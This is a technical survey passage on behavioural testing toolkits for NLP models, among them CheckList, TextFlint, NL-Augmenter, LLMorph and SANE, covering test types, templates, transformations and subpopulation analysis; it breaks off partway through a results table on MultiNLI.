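# Behavioural testing toolkits for NLP models: generated tests, weak subpopulations and training on the failures

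## What does a behavioural test check that an accuracy score does not?

Behavioural testing evaluates natural language processing (NLP) models, which label, translate or summarise text or answer questions about it. A tester gives the model chosen inputs and compares its outputs with what they should be, without looking at the model's code, weights or training data. Since 2020 several research groups have published toolkits that produce thousands of these tests. The best known is CheckList, and later toolkits apply its approach to large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. The toolkits' developers were dissatisfied with accuracy on held-out data, the usual measure of a model's quality.

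### Held-out accuracy and its limits

Before training a model, developers set aside some examples from the same source as the training data. They then run the trained model on these held-out examples and report the share it gets right. This takes little effort and makes models easy to rank. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), who introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the score a useful indicator but object to relying on it. Held-out examples carry the same biases as the training data, so a shortcut that works on one will usually work on the other, and the score may overstate how well the model does in real use. A single score also doesn't show developers where the model fails or how to fix it.

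*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that detects names in news articles. The model goes out of date as new names enter the news, but a test set from the old articles will not reveal this. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) points out that rare phenomena are as rare in the test set as in the language it samples. A model can therefore get most of them wrong and lose very little accuracy.

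Ribeiro and colleagues found that models can score well on real sentences containing negation and still mislabel many generated ones. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models widely used at the time, after training on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. BERT scored 91.5% and RoBERTa 93.9% on the roughly 18% of SST-2 validation sentences that contain some form of negation, only about a point below their overall scores. From these scores alone, a developer would conclude that both models could handle negation. But BERT mislabelled 74% of generated sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", and RoBERTa mislabelled 30%. This is probably because a real review usually contains other words that indicate its verdict, so a model can label it correctly while ignoring the "not".

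The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models were trained on film reviews, while the tests are about airlines. Some of the other negation tests have "neutral" as the correct answer, a label that was in neither model's training data. But the correct answer for the sentence about the pilot is "negative", which both models could give.

### Testing from the outside, without an answer key

CheckList takes its approach from software engineering, where "behavioural" or "black-box" testing means checking what a program does with its inputs without knowing its internal structure. A tester can therefore apply the same tests to models with different designs and training data, and to commercial services for which neither is known. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in this way.

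But anyone who makes up a new input also needs to know the correct output. Software engineers use the term *test oracle* for whatever decides whether a test has passed, and in NLP the oracle is usually a human-written label. Labels are expensive. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, cite a dataset of 96,000 question-answer pairs that cost 60,000 US dollars, or about 63 cents a pair. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that confidence in an LLM may require millions of test inputs, and that annotators may disagree about what counts as correct when several answers would do. Developers who give a ready-made LLM a few examples have often never collected labels for their task.

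*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test ordinary software when the correct output is hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. A tester can run the program in both directions without knowing the true distance, and if the two results differ, the program has a fault.

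A rule of this kind is a *metamorphic relation*: a known relation between the outputs for two or more related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, where f is the model:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs are related by R_in, the outputs should be related by R_out. For instance, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the model should give both the same label. The test reports a failure when the input relation holds and the output relation does not. Once someone has written down the relations and a program that produces suitable pairs, the test can be run on any number of texts without labelling them.

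Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) demonstrate the procedure on GPT-4o in *LLMORPH*. They gave the model a sentence stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. The prompt told the model to use only the information in the passage and to write "unknown" if that was not enough. GPT-4o answered "unknown", but after the tool added stray spaces to the input, it answered "cirque". The tool recorded a failure because the relation required the answer to stay the same when extra spaces were added.

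The relation shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. A person has to read the passage, which mentions only that glaciers form in cirques, to see that "unknown" was correct. The relation also cannot detect the error when the model gives the same wrong answer twice, which matters for how testers combine the different types of test.

### Three types of test

*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) defines CheckList's three types of test in the same form. Each test case has a list of inputs and an *expectation function* b, which takes the model's outputs for those inputs and returns 1 if they are as expected and 0 otherwise.

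A *minimum functionality test* (MFT) is a set of simple inputs with known correct answers, aimed at one specific behaviour. Each case has a single input x with a correct label y:

b = 1 if f(x) = y, and 0 otherwise

For the input "The movie was not good", a behavioural test checks that the model predicts "negative". An accuracy score also compares predictions with expected labels, but the inputs in a behavioural test all exercise one behaviour and contain little else that could help the model reach the right answer.

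An *invariance test* (INV) alters an input in a way that should leave the answer unchanged. Each case has an original text x₀ and one or more altered versions x₁ to xₖ:

b = 1 if f(xᵢ) = f(x₀) for every i from 1 to k, and 0 otherwise

One of CheckList's invariance tests changes the place names in tweets to airlines. A customer who wants the airline to be the first to fly to Cuba expresses the same sentiment as one who wants it to be the first to fly to Canada, so the model's prediction should not change. CheckList counts a failure only if the label changes and the model's probability also moves by more than 0.1.

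Even when the tester has labels, invariance tests can reveal instability that accuracy scores don't show. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes an edit that swaps easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in multiple-choice questions. The edit changed around fifty of each model's answers, but accuracy stayed almost the same because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

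A *directional expectation test* (DIR) alters an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. CheckList adds "You are lame." to the end of tweets to airlines and checks that the sentiment does not become more positive. If p(x) is the probability the model gives to "positive", then:

b = 1 if p(xᵢ) ≤ p(x₀) for every i from 1 to k, and 0 otherwise

Here too, CheckList allows a rise of up to 0.1. Other directional tests specify the label the altered input should receive. For example, if "England" is changed to "Turkey" in only one of two questions about a country's population, a model that detects duplicate questions should answer "not duplicates".

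Invariance and directional tests have the advantage of running on real, unlabelled text, but a useless model can pass them. A classifier that calls every text negative passes every invariance test because its answer never changes. It also passes the directional test with "You are lame." because its probability of "positive" never rises.

A model can satisfy invariance and directional tests by giving nearly constant answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth further trained a BERT sentiment model on these two types of CheckList test alone. It then labelled 95% of the SST-2 test sentences negative, although only 47% were. It labelled fewer than 1% of the sentences from the minimum functionality tests negative. The model had learned to give nearly the same answer to every sentence from the same source.

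Minimum functionality tests catch a model like this if the suite contains cases with opposite answers. The constant classifier passes a test of the behaviour "a negated positive statement is negative", because every case has the answer "negative", so the suite also needs sentences without the negation. Directional tests that name a target label give some protection as well. Luz de Araujo and Roth repeated the experiment on duplicate questions, where CheckList's directional tests are of this kind, and the model's answers stayed close to the true proportions. But no one type of test is sufficient, since minimum functionality tests cover only the simple sentences that testers have thought to write, and a model can pass them and still change its prediction when a place name in a real tweet is changed.

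### The capability matrix

CheckList therefore arranges its tests in a matrix. The columns are the three test types. The rows are *capabilities*, the broad skills that a task calls for, and each cell can hold several tests. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities to start from:

- vocabulary and parts of speech
- taxonomy, such as synonyms and antonyms
- robustness to typos and irrelevant changes
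- named entities
- fairness
- the order of events in time
- negation
- coreference, or working out whom "he" or "she" refers to
- semantic roles, or who did what to whom
- logic, such as consistency between answers

They do not consider the list complete and expect users to add capabilities that matter for their own task. The table below shows part of the matrix for sentiment analysis, with one example in each cell.

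| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "That cabin crew is extraordinary" is positive | Swapping one neutral word for another does not change the label | Adding "You are lame." does not make the sentiment more positive |
| Robustness | – | Misspelling "thanks" as "thakns" does not change the label | – |
| Order of events | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive | – | Putting "I used to think" before a statement does not raise the model's confidence |
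| Negation | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral | – | – |

Some cells in the matrix stay empty because the combination makes little sense or because nobody has thought of a test for it. The matrix is mainly a prompt for testers, who might otherwise write only a few minimum functionality tests for each capability. Those tests alone would have missed a weakness in Google's commercial sentiment model. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, the model failed none of the minimum functionality cases for named entities, but it failed 20.8% of the invariance cases that changed a place name.

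A test with no failures is weaker evidence about a model than a test with many. The commercial sentiment models all correctly labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the models were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

### Transformations and adversarial attacks

A *transformation*, which many papers call a perturbation, is the rule or program that alters a text for an invariance or directional test. An *adversarial attack* also alters texts, often by the same means, such as swapping a word for a synonym, but it queries the model to do so. In *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), attacks need the prediction scores of the model under test, while transformations never query it.

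*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) treats an attack as a search with four parts. A transformation generates changes to the text. A set of constraints rejects changes that break the grammar or alter the meaning too much. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, for example because the model's label has changed. A search method queries the model repeatedly and keeps the most promising changes until one succeeds. In the paper's example, a BERT classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When the attack replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence. Some attacks use the model's internal gradients to choose which word to swap, so they are not black-box tests.

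The two procedures measure different things. Tan and colleagues describe them as average-case and worst-case tests. Suppose that C is a set of altered versions of one input, all with the correct answer y, and that S scores the model's answer against y:

average-case score = the mean of S(y, f(c)) over all c in C

worst-case score = the lowest S(y, f(c)) over all c in C

A model can score far lower on a behavioural test than on ordinary sentences. Morris and colleagues report that a small sentiment classifier labelled 77.3% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 2.2% after an attack called TextFooler replaced words with the most damaging synonyms it could find.

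Neither figure is easy to interpret. Tan and colleagues warn that CheckList may overestimate a model's reliability, because people wrote most of its examples by hand and cannot foresee which inputs will make a large model fail. They also note that early attacks often changed a sentence's meaning, and therefore its correct answer, which exaggerated the attacks' success. Transformations are more practical for comparing models because they don't depend on the model, so every model can be tested on the same altered texts, whereas an attack produces a different set for each one.

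### The main toolkits

CheckList was released in 2020 as a method and open-source software, with ready-made test suites for sentiment analysis, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. Robustness Gym followed in January 2021. Goel and colleagues, from Stanford University, Salesforce and the University of North Carolina, had noticed that each existing tool supported only some kinds of evaluation, so they combined four kinds in one interface: transformations, attacks, separately written test sets and *subpopulations*, which are parts of a dataset that share some property, such as film reviews of fewer than 50 words.

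TextFlint, from Fudan University, followed two months later. It covers 12 tasks in English and Chinese and has 20 general transformations, 60 task-specific ones, subpopulations, and 16 attacks taken from TextAttack. For NL-Augmenter (December 2021), Dhole and colleagues invited other researchers to contribute transformations as short programs in return for co-authorship. They collected 117 transformations and 23 filters for picking out subpopulations.

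Newer tools are designed to test LLMs. For LLMorph, Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, catalogued 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks and implemented 36. An LLM prompt contains an instruction as well as a text, and LLMorph changes only the text so that the outputs before and after the change remain comparable.

In *Brittlebench*, which Meta researchers first released in March 2026, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue that a single accuracy score mixes up how hard the questions are for a model with how sensitive the model is to their wording. Their software changes existing benchmark questions without altering their meaning, then estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from difficulty and how much from wording. They tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as well as open models.

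IBM's perturber, from October 2026, deliberately does much less. It applies one of 68 transformations at a time, but doesn't run a model or compute a score. Tran built it because research groups kept programming their own versions of the same edits, so two studies that reported results for "typos" might have changed the text in different ways.

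## How do the toolkits generate test cases?

A tester who needs thousands of test cases can use CheckList to write new sentences or alter existing texts. Ribeiro and colleagues favour new sentences for phenomena that are rare in the available data, though writing them by hand is slow and the writer soon runs out of ideas. A program that alters texts is harder to write, but it can turn a whole dataset into tests.

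### Templates and word lists

To get more out of each idea, a CheckList user turns a sentence into a *template*, in which named slots stand in for some of the words. "I didn't love the food" becomes:

I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

The user then supplies a word list for each slot, such as "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the positive verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing. The software writes out every combination of entries (the Cartesian product of the lists), which here gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. The user sets the expected answer, "negative", once for the whole template, so every combination has to express dislike.

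CheckList helps users build word lists by using RoBERTa to fill in a missing word. For "I really {mask} the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The user sorts them into positive, negative and neutral lists, which can be reused in other tests. Sorting matters because "regret" fits the sentence as well as "loved" does, and if it were put in the positive list, every sentence generated with it would have the wrong expected answer. Some templates need no sorting. For example, "This is a good {mask}" produces nouns, and nearly any noun works.

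The software also comes with lists of common first and last names, cities, countries, nationalities and religions. To find synonyms, it can take candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and use RoBERTa's suggestions to narrow them to the ones that suit the sentence.

### 864 cases from one template

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTestForge*, print a complete template for sentences like the one about the pilot and the Tuesday, where neutral words separate the negation from the praise:

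{neg}, given {neutral}, that {i} {pos_verb_present} {the} {air_noun}.

| Slot | Word list | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| neg | I don't think; I can't say; I wouldn't say | 3 |
| neutral | that I am from Brazil; my history with airplanes | 2 |
| i | I; we | 2 |
| pos_verb_present | like; enjoy; appreciate; love; recommend; admire; value; welcome | 8 |
| the | this; that; the | 3 |
| air_noun | flight; seat; pilot | 3 |

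The template yields 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 864 sentences, all with the expected answer "negative". One of them is "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight." Others are grammatical but hard to imagine anyone writing, such as "I can't say, given that I am from Brazil, that we welcome that seat."

The 864 sentences share one structure and draw on only 21 list entries, so they are not 864 independent observations. Suppose a model fails only on the phrase "my history with airplanes". It then fails 432 cases, or 50%. If its only weakness is the verb "value", it fails 108. The usual margin of error, about 3 percentage points for a 50% failure rate in 864 independent cases, is too narrow here, because replacing one phrase in the list could bring the rate down to zero. A ninth verb would add 108 cases, but the tester would learn about only one more verb.

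The extra cases are still useful because a model may handle "didn't" but fail on "can't say I", and a tester with five hand-written sentences could easily miss this. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked NLP practitioners to write tests, those with templates and RoBERTa's suggestions produced an average of 198 cases per test, while those with only a list of capabilities produced 5. The second group often tested the right behaviour with too little variety to expose a fault. However, a tester needs several templates with different structures to learn about negation in general.

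### One sentence through TextFlint

TextFlint starts from existing texts. The user provides a dataset and a configuration file that names the task and the transformations to run. Gui and colleagues designed the same code to work on data for very different tasks, so the software converts each example into a common structure, a *sample* made up of typed *fields*. For example, a sentiment sample needs a text and a label, while a sample for detecting names needs a label for each word.

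TextFlint passes a sentence, such as the paper's example "He loves NLP", to spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. spaCy splits the sentence into three *tokens*, the units that the transformations work on, and tags "He" as a pronoun, "loves" as a verb and "NLP" as a noun. It also produces a *parse*, a map of the grammatical links between words, in which "He" is the subject of "loves" and "NLP" is its object. Different transformations use different parts of this information. One that inserts an adverb has to locate the verb, and one that removes a clause has to locate where the clause begins and ends.

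The transformation SwapSyn replaces words with synonyms, changing the sentence to "He likes NLP". It finds the synonyms in WordNet or by comparing *word embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways.

A component called the validator then compares the new text with the old one. It can calculate five measures:

- perplexity, or how unexpected the language model GPT-2 finds the wording (fluent text usually scores low)
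- the share of words that the transformation replaced, here one in three
- edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other, here two letters
- semantic similarity, which another model estimates by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists
- BLEU, a score for the word sequences that the two texts have in common

TextFlint uses these measures to discard unacceptable texts, then saves each of the rest beside its original. But the measures are a weak check on whether the expected answer still holds. "He hates NLP" reverses the original's meaning, yet it would also replace only one word in three, with an edit distance of three letters. Of the five measures, semantic similarity is the most likely to catch the reversal. Perplexity can mislead even as a test of whether a word fits. In *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues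 (2020) considered using it to choose antonyms but found it only 38.4% accurate on a random sample.

### The transformation catalogue

TextFlint has 20 universal transformations, which suit most tasks, and 60 task-specific ones. Gui and colleagues took ideas from linguistics and grouped most of the transformations by the aspect of language they alter: *morphology* (the forms of words), relations between words such as synonymy, *syntax* (the structure of sentences) and *pragmatics* (the way context affects meaning).

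| Group | Universal examples | Task-specific examples |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | Contraction: "will not" → "won't"; Keyboard: "word" → "worf" | SwapPrefix, for tagging parts of speech: "pre-fixed" → "trans-fixed" |
| Word relations | SwapSyn: "loves" → "likes"; SwapAnt: a word → its antonym | SwapName, for splitting Chinese text into words: one personal name → another |
| Syntax | MLMSuggestion: "a good history lesson" → "a good story" | DoubleDenial, for sentiment: "I love NLP" → "I don't hate NLP" |
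| Pragmatics | TwitterType: adds a username and a link | AddSum, for sentiment: adds a summary of the film under review |

The pragmatic transformations draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which describe how people cooperate when they talk. One maxim is to say no more and no less than the occasion requires, which AddSum breaks by adding unneeded background. Another is to be orderly, which the RndShuffle transformation breaks by shuffling a paragraph's sentences. People often break the maxims and still understand each other, so Gui and colleagues expect a good model to handle such text too.

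Task-specific transformations can target a known difficulty. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so software has to work out where each word ends. SwapName changes the name in the sentence 我朝小明挥了挥手 ("I waved at Xiao Ming") to 向明 (Xiang Ming). The name's first character now forms a common word, 朝向 ("towards"), with the character before it, so a model can split the sentence in the wrong place.

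A few more transformations target patterns in how models behave. BackTrans paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. Overlap is for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. It builds pairs with nearly the same words, such as "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors", to catch models that treat shared words as proof that one statement follows from the other.

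Gui and colleagues applied the transformations to 24 well-known datasets and published 6,903 altered versions, which users can download instead of generating their own.

### What happens to the expected answer

The software must work out the expected answer for a new text before using it as a test. A transformation that changes "will not" to "won't" can keep the old label, whether the task is sentiment analysis or translation.

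In other cases the label has to change. Whether it does depends on the task as well as the edit. One of TextFlint's transformations turns "John lives in Ireland" into "John doesn't live in Ireland". If the task is to find names, the answer stays the same, because John is still a person and Ireland is still a place. But if the task is to decide whether the sentence follows from a passage about John's life in Ireland, the answer changes from "follows" to "contradicts". TextFlint can also replace "apple" with "imponderable" in "There is an apple on the desk". Both words are nouns here, so the sentence is still a fair test of part-of-speech tagging, but it would be a poor test for almost any other task.

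Sometimes changing a sentence leaves its labels the same but shifts their positions. In name detection, the expected answer is a set of spans, which record where each name starts and ends. TextFlint's SwapLonger replaces abbreviations with their full forms, for example "USTC" with "University of Science and Technology of China". In "Li studied at USTC in Hefei", the organisation is token 4 and the place is token 6. After the replacement, the organisation occupies tokens 4 to 10 and the place is token 12. If the software kept the old positions, the expected answer would label "University" as an organisation and "Science" as a place, and a model that found every name correctly would fail.

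### Three versions of a restaurant review

Labels are hardest to handle when one sentence contains several opinions. *Aspect-based sentiment analysis* is the task of identifying what a reviewer thinks of one particular thing, the target. In "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", the target might be the burgers. Xing, Jin and colleagues noticed that the standard test sets of restaurant and laptop reviews, published in 2014, hardly test this skill. In about 80% of the restaurant cases and 84% of the laptop cases, the reviewer feels the same way about everything in the sentence, so a model could score well by classifying the sentiment of the whole sentence and ignoring the target.

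TextFlint adopted three transformations from earlier work that separate a reviewer's opinion of the target from their other opinions. RevTgt reverses the opinion of the target, RevNon reverses the opinions of everything else, and AddDiff adds new things about which the reviewer has the opposite opinion.

| Version | Text | Expected answer for "burgers" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries. | positive |
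| RevTgt | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries. | negative |
| RevNon | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries. | positive |
| AddDiff | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | positive |

RevTgt uses annotations that other researchers had added to the reviews to find the words that express the opinion about the burgers. It looks up antonyms of "tasty" in WordNet and drops any that are a different part of speech. It then picks one at random, giving priority to words that already occur in the dataset. If it finds no suitable antonym, it adds a negation, so that "The menu changes seasonally" becomes "The menu does not change seasonally", although it is debatable whether the new sentence is a complaint. Finally, it corrects the conjunction, using "and" between opinions that agree and "but" between opinions that conflict.

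RevNon uses the same method on the other things the reviewer rates. If the reviewer's opinion of one of them is already the opposite of their opinion of the target, RevNon strengthens it with an adverb. With "food" as the target, "It has great food and a reasonable price, but the service is poor" becomes "It has great food but an unreasonable price, and the service is extremely poor." The food is still great, so the expected answer for "food" remains positive.

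For AddDiff, Xing, Jin and colleagues used a parser to extract the phrase around each opinion word in the whole dataset, collecting phrases such as "service is severely slow". The transformation then picks one to three phrases about things the review doesn't mention, with the opposite sentiment to the target's, and adds them to the end. Because the additions always come last, a model that relies most on the start of a sentence has an unearned advantage on this test. The edits in RevTgt and RevNon have no fixed position.

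The three transformations expanded the restaurant test set from 1,120 to 3,530 cases and the laptop set from 638 to 1,877, and human judges corrected the sentences that had come out wrong. Not every transformation fits every text, however. When Gui and colleagues ran the three on 847 restaurant cases with clear opinion words, RevTgt and AddDiff each produced 847 new cases but RevNon produced only 582, probably because many of the reviews had no other opinion to alter.

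### Chaining transformations

Real texts often have several peculiarities at once, so testers may want to apply one transformation after another. In TextFlint's configuration file, a user can list transformations separately, which gives a test set for each, or chain them, so that each one works on the text and labels the previous one produced.

The order of transformations can change the result. Tran gives the example of two transformations in perturber, one that capitalises each word and one that removes the space between two words. Capitalising first turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld". Removing the space first produces the single word "helloworld", which then becomes "Helloworld". An earlier transformation can also prevent a later one from having any effect. If a typo has already turned "USTC" into "UTSC", SwapLonger will no longer recognise the abbreviation. A study that chains transformations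 therefore has to report their order.

Chaining transformations also makes failures harder to explain. In TextFlint's tests of eight natural language inference models, changing numbers lowered average accuracy by 35.4 percentage points, and swapping synonyms lowered it by 6.5. The two together lowered it by 37.7. A developer who saw only the combined result could not tell that changing the numbers had caused nearly all of the drop.

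### Collecting and standardising transformations

A small team can think of a limited number of ways to vary a text, mostly in the languages its members speak. Dhole and colleagues therefore gathered NL-Augmenter's transformations from outside contributors through a workshop on GitHub. The organisers supplied a template for each common data format, such as a single sentence, a pair of texts or a question with its answer. Each contributor filled in the code to generate altered versions of a text and listed the tasks and languages it was meant for. Reviewers expected a consistent coding style and examples showing what the program did, and they encouraged original ideas.

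The result is much more varied than TextFlint's catalogue. Contributors wrote transformations that convert units of measurement, swap grammatical gender in Spanish and German, imitate typing errors in Indian languages, replace letters with ones that look alike, and put sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. Many of these transformations change the meaning slightly. Dhole and colleagues accepted this deliberately because, in their view, linguists count two sentences as paraphrases when they mean roughly the same thing, even if they are not logically equivalent.

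To help users choose, each transformation has tags for its purpose, task, language and method, and for its effect on meaning, grammar and naturalness. The tags for meaning range from "always preserved" to "always changed". People assigned the tags by hand, using their own judgement, so the tags are a rough guide at best. Dhole and colleagues ran the transformations on four models and found that the tasks contributors had recommended for a transformation did not reliably predict the tasks on which it caused trouble. A user who wants an invariance test still has to read the examples and decide whether the expected answer stays the same.

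With perturber, Tran concentrates on making each transformation reproducible. A call to the software has this form:

perturb(text, name, params, seed)

Here "name" specifies the transformation and "params" holds any settings. The *seed* is a number that fixes the software's random choices, such as which letters to mistype. Two researchers who use the same text, name, settings and seed will get identical output. To chain transformations, users pass the output of each call to the next, so the order is visible in their own code.

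The catalogue includes many changes that a person might make without noticing, such as a doubled space, a missing apostrophe, curly quotation marks instead of straight ones, and "1,000" for "1000". Tran ran each of the 63 deterministic transformations 20 times across five seeds and got the same output every time for a given seed.

The software keeps these apart from 16 transformations for which a language model does the writing, such as paraphrasing a question, making it more formal, or translating it into another language and back. A model may word a paraphrase differently on each call, so Tran makes no promise of reproducibility for them. Anyone who wants to repeat such a test has to save the text itself. (The two groups add up to more than the public catalogue of 68, because they include ten optional transformations that run Brittlebench's own code and one that Tran withheld for licensing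 reasons.)

### Test cases written by language models

Language models can write sentences that no set of rules or word lists would produce. LLMorph uses ordinary code for simpler relations, such as adding a random sentence, and a language model for harder ones, such as paraphrasing. Cho and colleagues give this model a few examples of the change they want. By default, it is also the model under test. This is convenient, but a model may handle its own phrasing better than text from another source, which would make the test too easy.

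In an earlier project, *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) had GPT-3.5 write complete test cases. They started from HateCheck, a 2021 test suite for models that detect hate speech, which covers 29 functionalities, many of them with templates like "You are just a [SLUR] to me." They object that such sentences are simpler than real posts and that HateCheck uses the same templates for every target group, although people attack different groups in different ways. They described 24 of the functionalities to GPT-3.5 and asked for 40 messages for each combination of functionality and target group.

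Jin and colleagues checked the generated messages with a second model, trained for natural language inference. Given a message and a statement about it, this model judged whether the statement followed from the message. One functionality, for example, is a hateful statement that a negation makes harmless. The model first checked whether "That text contains a negation" followed from the message. If it did, the software removed the negation and used the model to check whether the remaining text was hateful. GPT-3.5's sentence "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered" failed the first check. It is harmless, as required, but contains no negation, so it would not have tested this functionality.

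The filter kept 4,731 of 5,874 messages. These repeated each other's wording less than HateCheck's sentences did and were more fluent as measured by GPT-2, with an average perplexity of about 22 compared with 67 for HateCheck's. But an expert who checked a sample judged that about one in nine of the messages that passed the filter did not test the intended functionality. A person who writes a template decides what its sentences test, but a message that a model writes freely can have the right label without testing the intended functionality. GPT-3.5 did particularly badly with harmless words that look like slurs. For transgender people, it once wrote "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!", which contains no such word.

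AutoTestForge has the model write templates instead. Xing, Ma and colleagues estimate that a person needs about an hour for five to seven templates. They ask a language model for a sentence structure, a template, word lists and a label, and tell it to rate each template's fluency and return only those it scores at 9.5 out of 10 or higher. CheckList then fills in the slots, and a word-guessing model varies the results further. Finally, several models vote on each case. If x is the test case, l(x) its original label and M₁ to M_N the voting models, then:

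consistency score of x = (number of models for which Mᵢ(x) = l(x)) / N

The software uses the votes to pick out dependable cases and correct labels that appear wrong. This can remove careless mistakes, but it is risky for the sentences that behavioural tests are meant to find. On CheckList's sentences with neutral words between the negation and the praise, the three commercial models failed at least 98% of cases, and BERT failed most. If those four had voted with RoBERTa, the majority would usually have rejected the correct label. Voting cannot correct an error that most of the models share, though newer models may do better on these sentences.

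In both projects, people still chose what to test. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automates that choice too. Its system tests *LLM judges*, language models that score texts for qualities such as toxicity or faithfulness to a source. Ludwick and Hsiao describe earlier systems as partial steps towards this automation. In AdaTest (2022), a model proposed tests while a user selected and organised them. In SynthEval (2024), a model generated difficult cases, and experts then designed templates from them.

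Ludwick and Hsiao argue that a fixed list of transformations works poorly for judges because the expected answer depends on what the judge measures. For instance, adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. SANE therefore starts from six general requirements. For example, a score should rise when a text has more of the quality being measured, and repeated scoring should give similar results. An AI agent reads the judge's instructions and code, along with some sample texts. It lists the capabilities the judge needs, works out a transformation and an expected relation for each, and writes the test cases.

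For a toxicity judge, the agent identified the ability to recognise insults that contain no swearing. It took a neutral sentence about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a remark that the local association functioned at the level of a daycare room and needed its documents in large print, with pictures. If s is the judge's score and ε a small allowance for random variation, the expected relation is:

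s(altered text) ≥ s(original text) − ε

This is a directional expectation test, which a judge fails only if its score drops by more than the allowance. A judge that looked only for swear words could still pass by giving both texts the same score.

The agent can go wrong at several points, so Ludwick and Hsiao check three conditions separately. The transformation and its expected relation must suit the judge's purpose (A), the new text must actually contain the intended change (Z), and the expected relation must hold for that particular text (I). The probability that a randomly chosen case is valid is:

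Pr(A, Z, I) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z given A) × Pr(I given A and Z)

If each of the three probabilities were 90%, only about 73% of cases would be valid. SANE keeps a transformation only if more than half of its sampled cases meet all three conditions. Language models make these checks too, so they could miss an error that they share with the agent.

Across five kinds of judge, SANE produced 108 different transformations that suited the judge's purpose, compared with seven from the Judge Reliability Harness, an existing tool. Both used Claude Opus 5 and the same 1,200 sample texts. Much of the gap arises because the harness has a fixed library, which can't grow when the tester adds another judge. After the checks on individual cases, SANE still had 3.7 times as many usable groups of tests as the harness.

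## How do the toolkits find the subpopulations on which a model is weak?

Subpopulation analysis looks for weaknesses in an existing labelled dataset. The tester sorts or filters the data by some property, such as length, and scores the model separately on each part. The existing labels serve as the expected answers, and because the text is not edited, they can't be made wrong by a change to it. The tester runs the model only once and can then regroup the same predictions in many ways, so Goel and colleagues suggest the method for testers with little computing power. But it only works on labelled data, and it can't test cases that the dataset lacks.

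### Defining a slice

TextFlint has four built-in kinds of subpopulation, or *slice*:

- length: the shortest or longest 20% of the texts
- fluency: the 20% that a language model finds most or least predictable
- phrase matching: texts that contain certain words, such as negations or question words
- gender: texts with pronouns for men or for women

The length and fluency cutoffs are relative to the dataset. A "long" tweet may be shorter than a "short" news article, so a tester can't compare the long slices of two datasets directly.

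Robustness Gym lets users write their own definitions of subpopulations. It first runs tools such as spaCy on every example and stores the results, which a slice builder then uses to select a subpopulation, or slice. To study gender in natural language inference, for example, a user can apply the one-line definition HasPhrase(['her', 'she']) to the second sentence of each pair. For a numerical property, the user supplies a scoring function. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, the function calculates the difference in length between the two sentences and the slice builder keeps the top 10%. A low score on this slice could mean that the model treats similar length as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. Other slices might depend on a text's topic, the origin of the names in it, or sarcasm, which people have to label by hand. Users can save their slices as a *testbench*, which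 records how each one was made, so that another team can score a different model on the same examples.

Definitions written as code are more repeatable than descriptions in words. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) asked ten people who had built reading-comprehension models to recreate a category of error from an earlier paper, "imprecise answer boundaries". The participants wrote queries that selected the matching errors from a whole dataset. They were very confident that their queries matched the paper's category, but the queries covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. One participant accepted answers up to two words off at either end, while another required a high overlap with the correct answer.

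### Eight models on MultiNLI

Gui and colleagues applied TextFlint's four kinds of slice to MultiNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. They tested eight models from the BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight models.

| Property | Higher-scoring slice | Lower-scoring slice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | More fluent: 86.87% | Less fluent: 86.27% | 0.60 |
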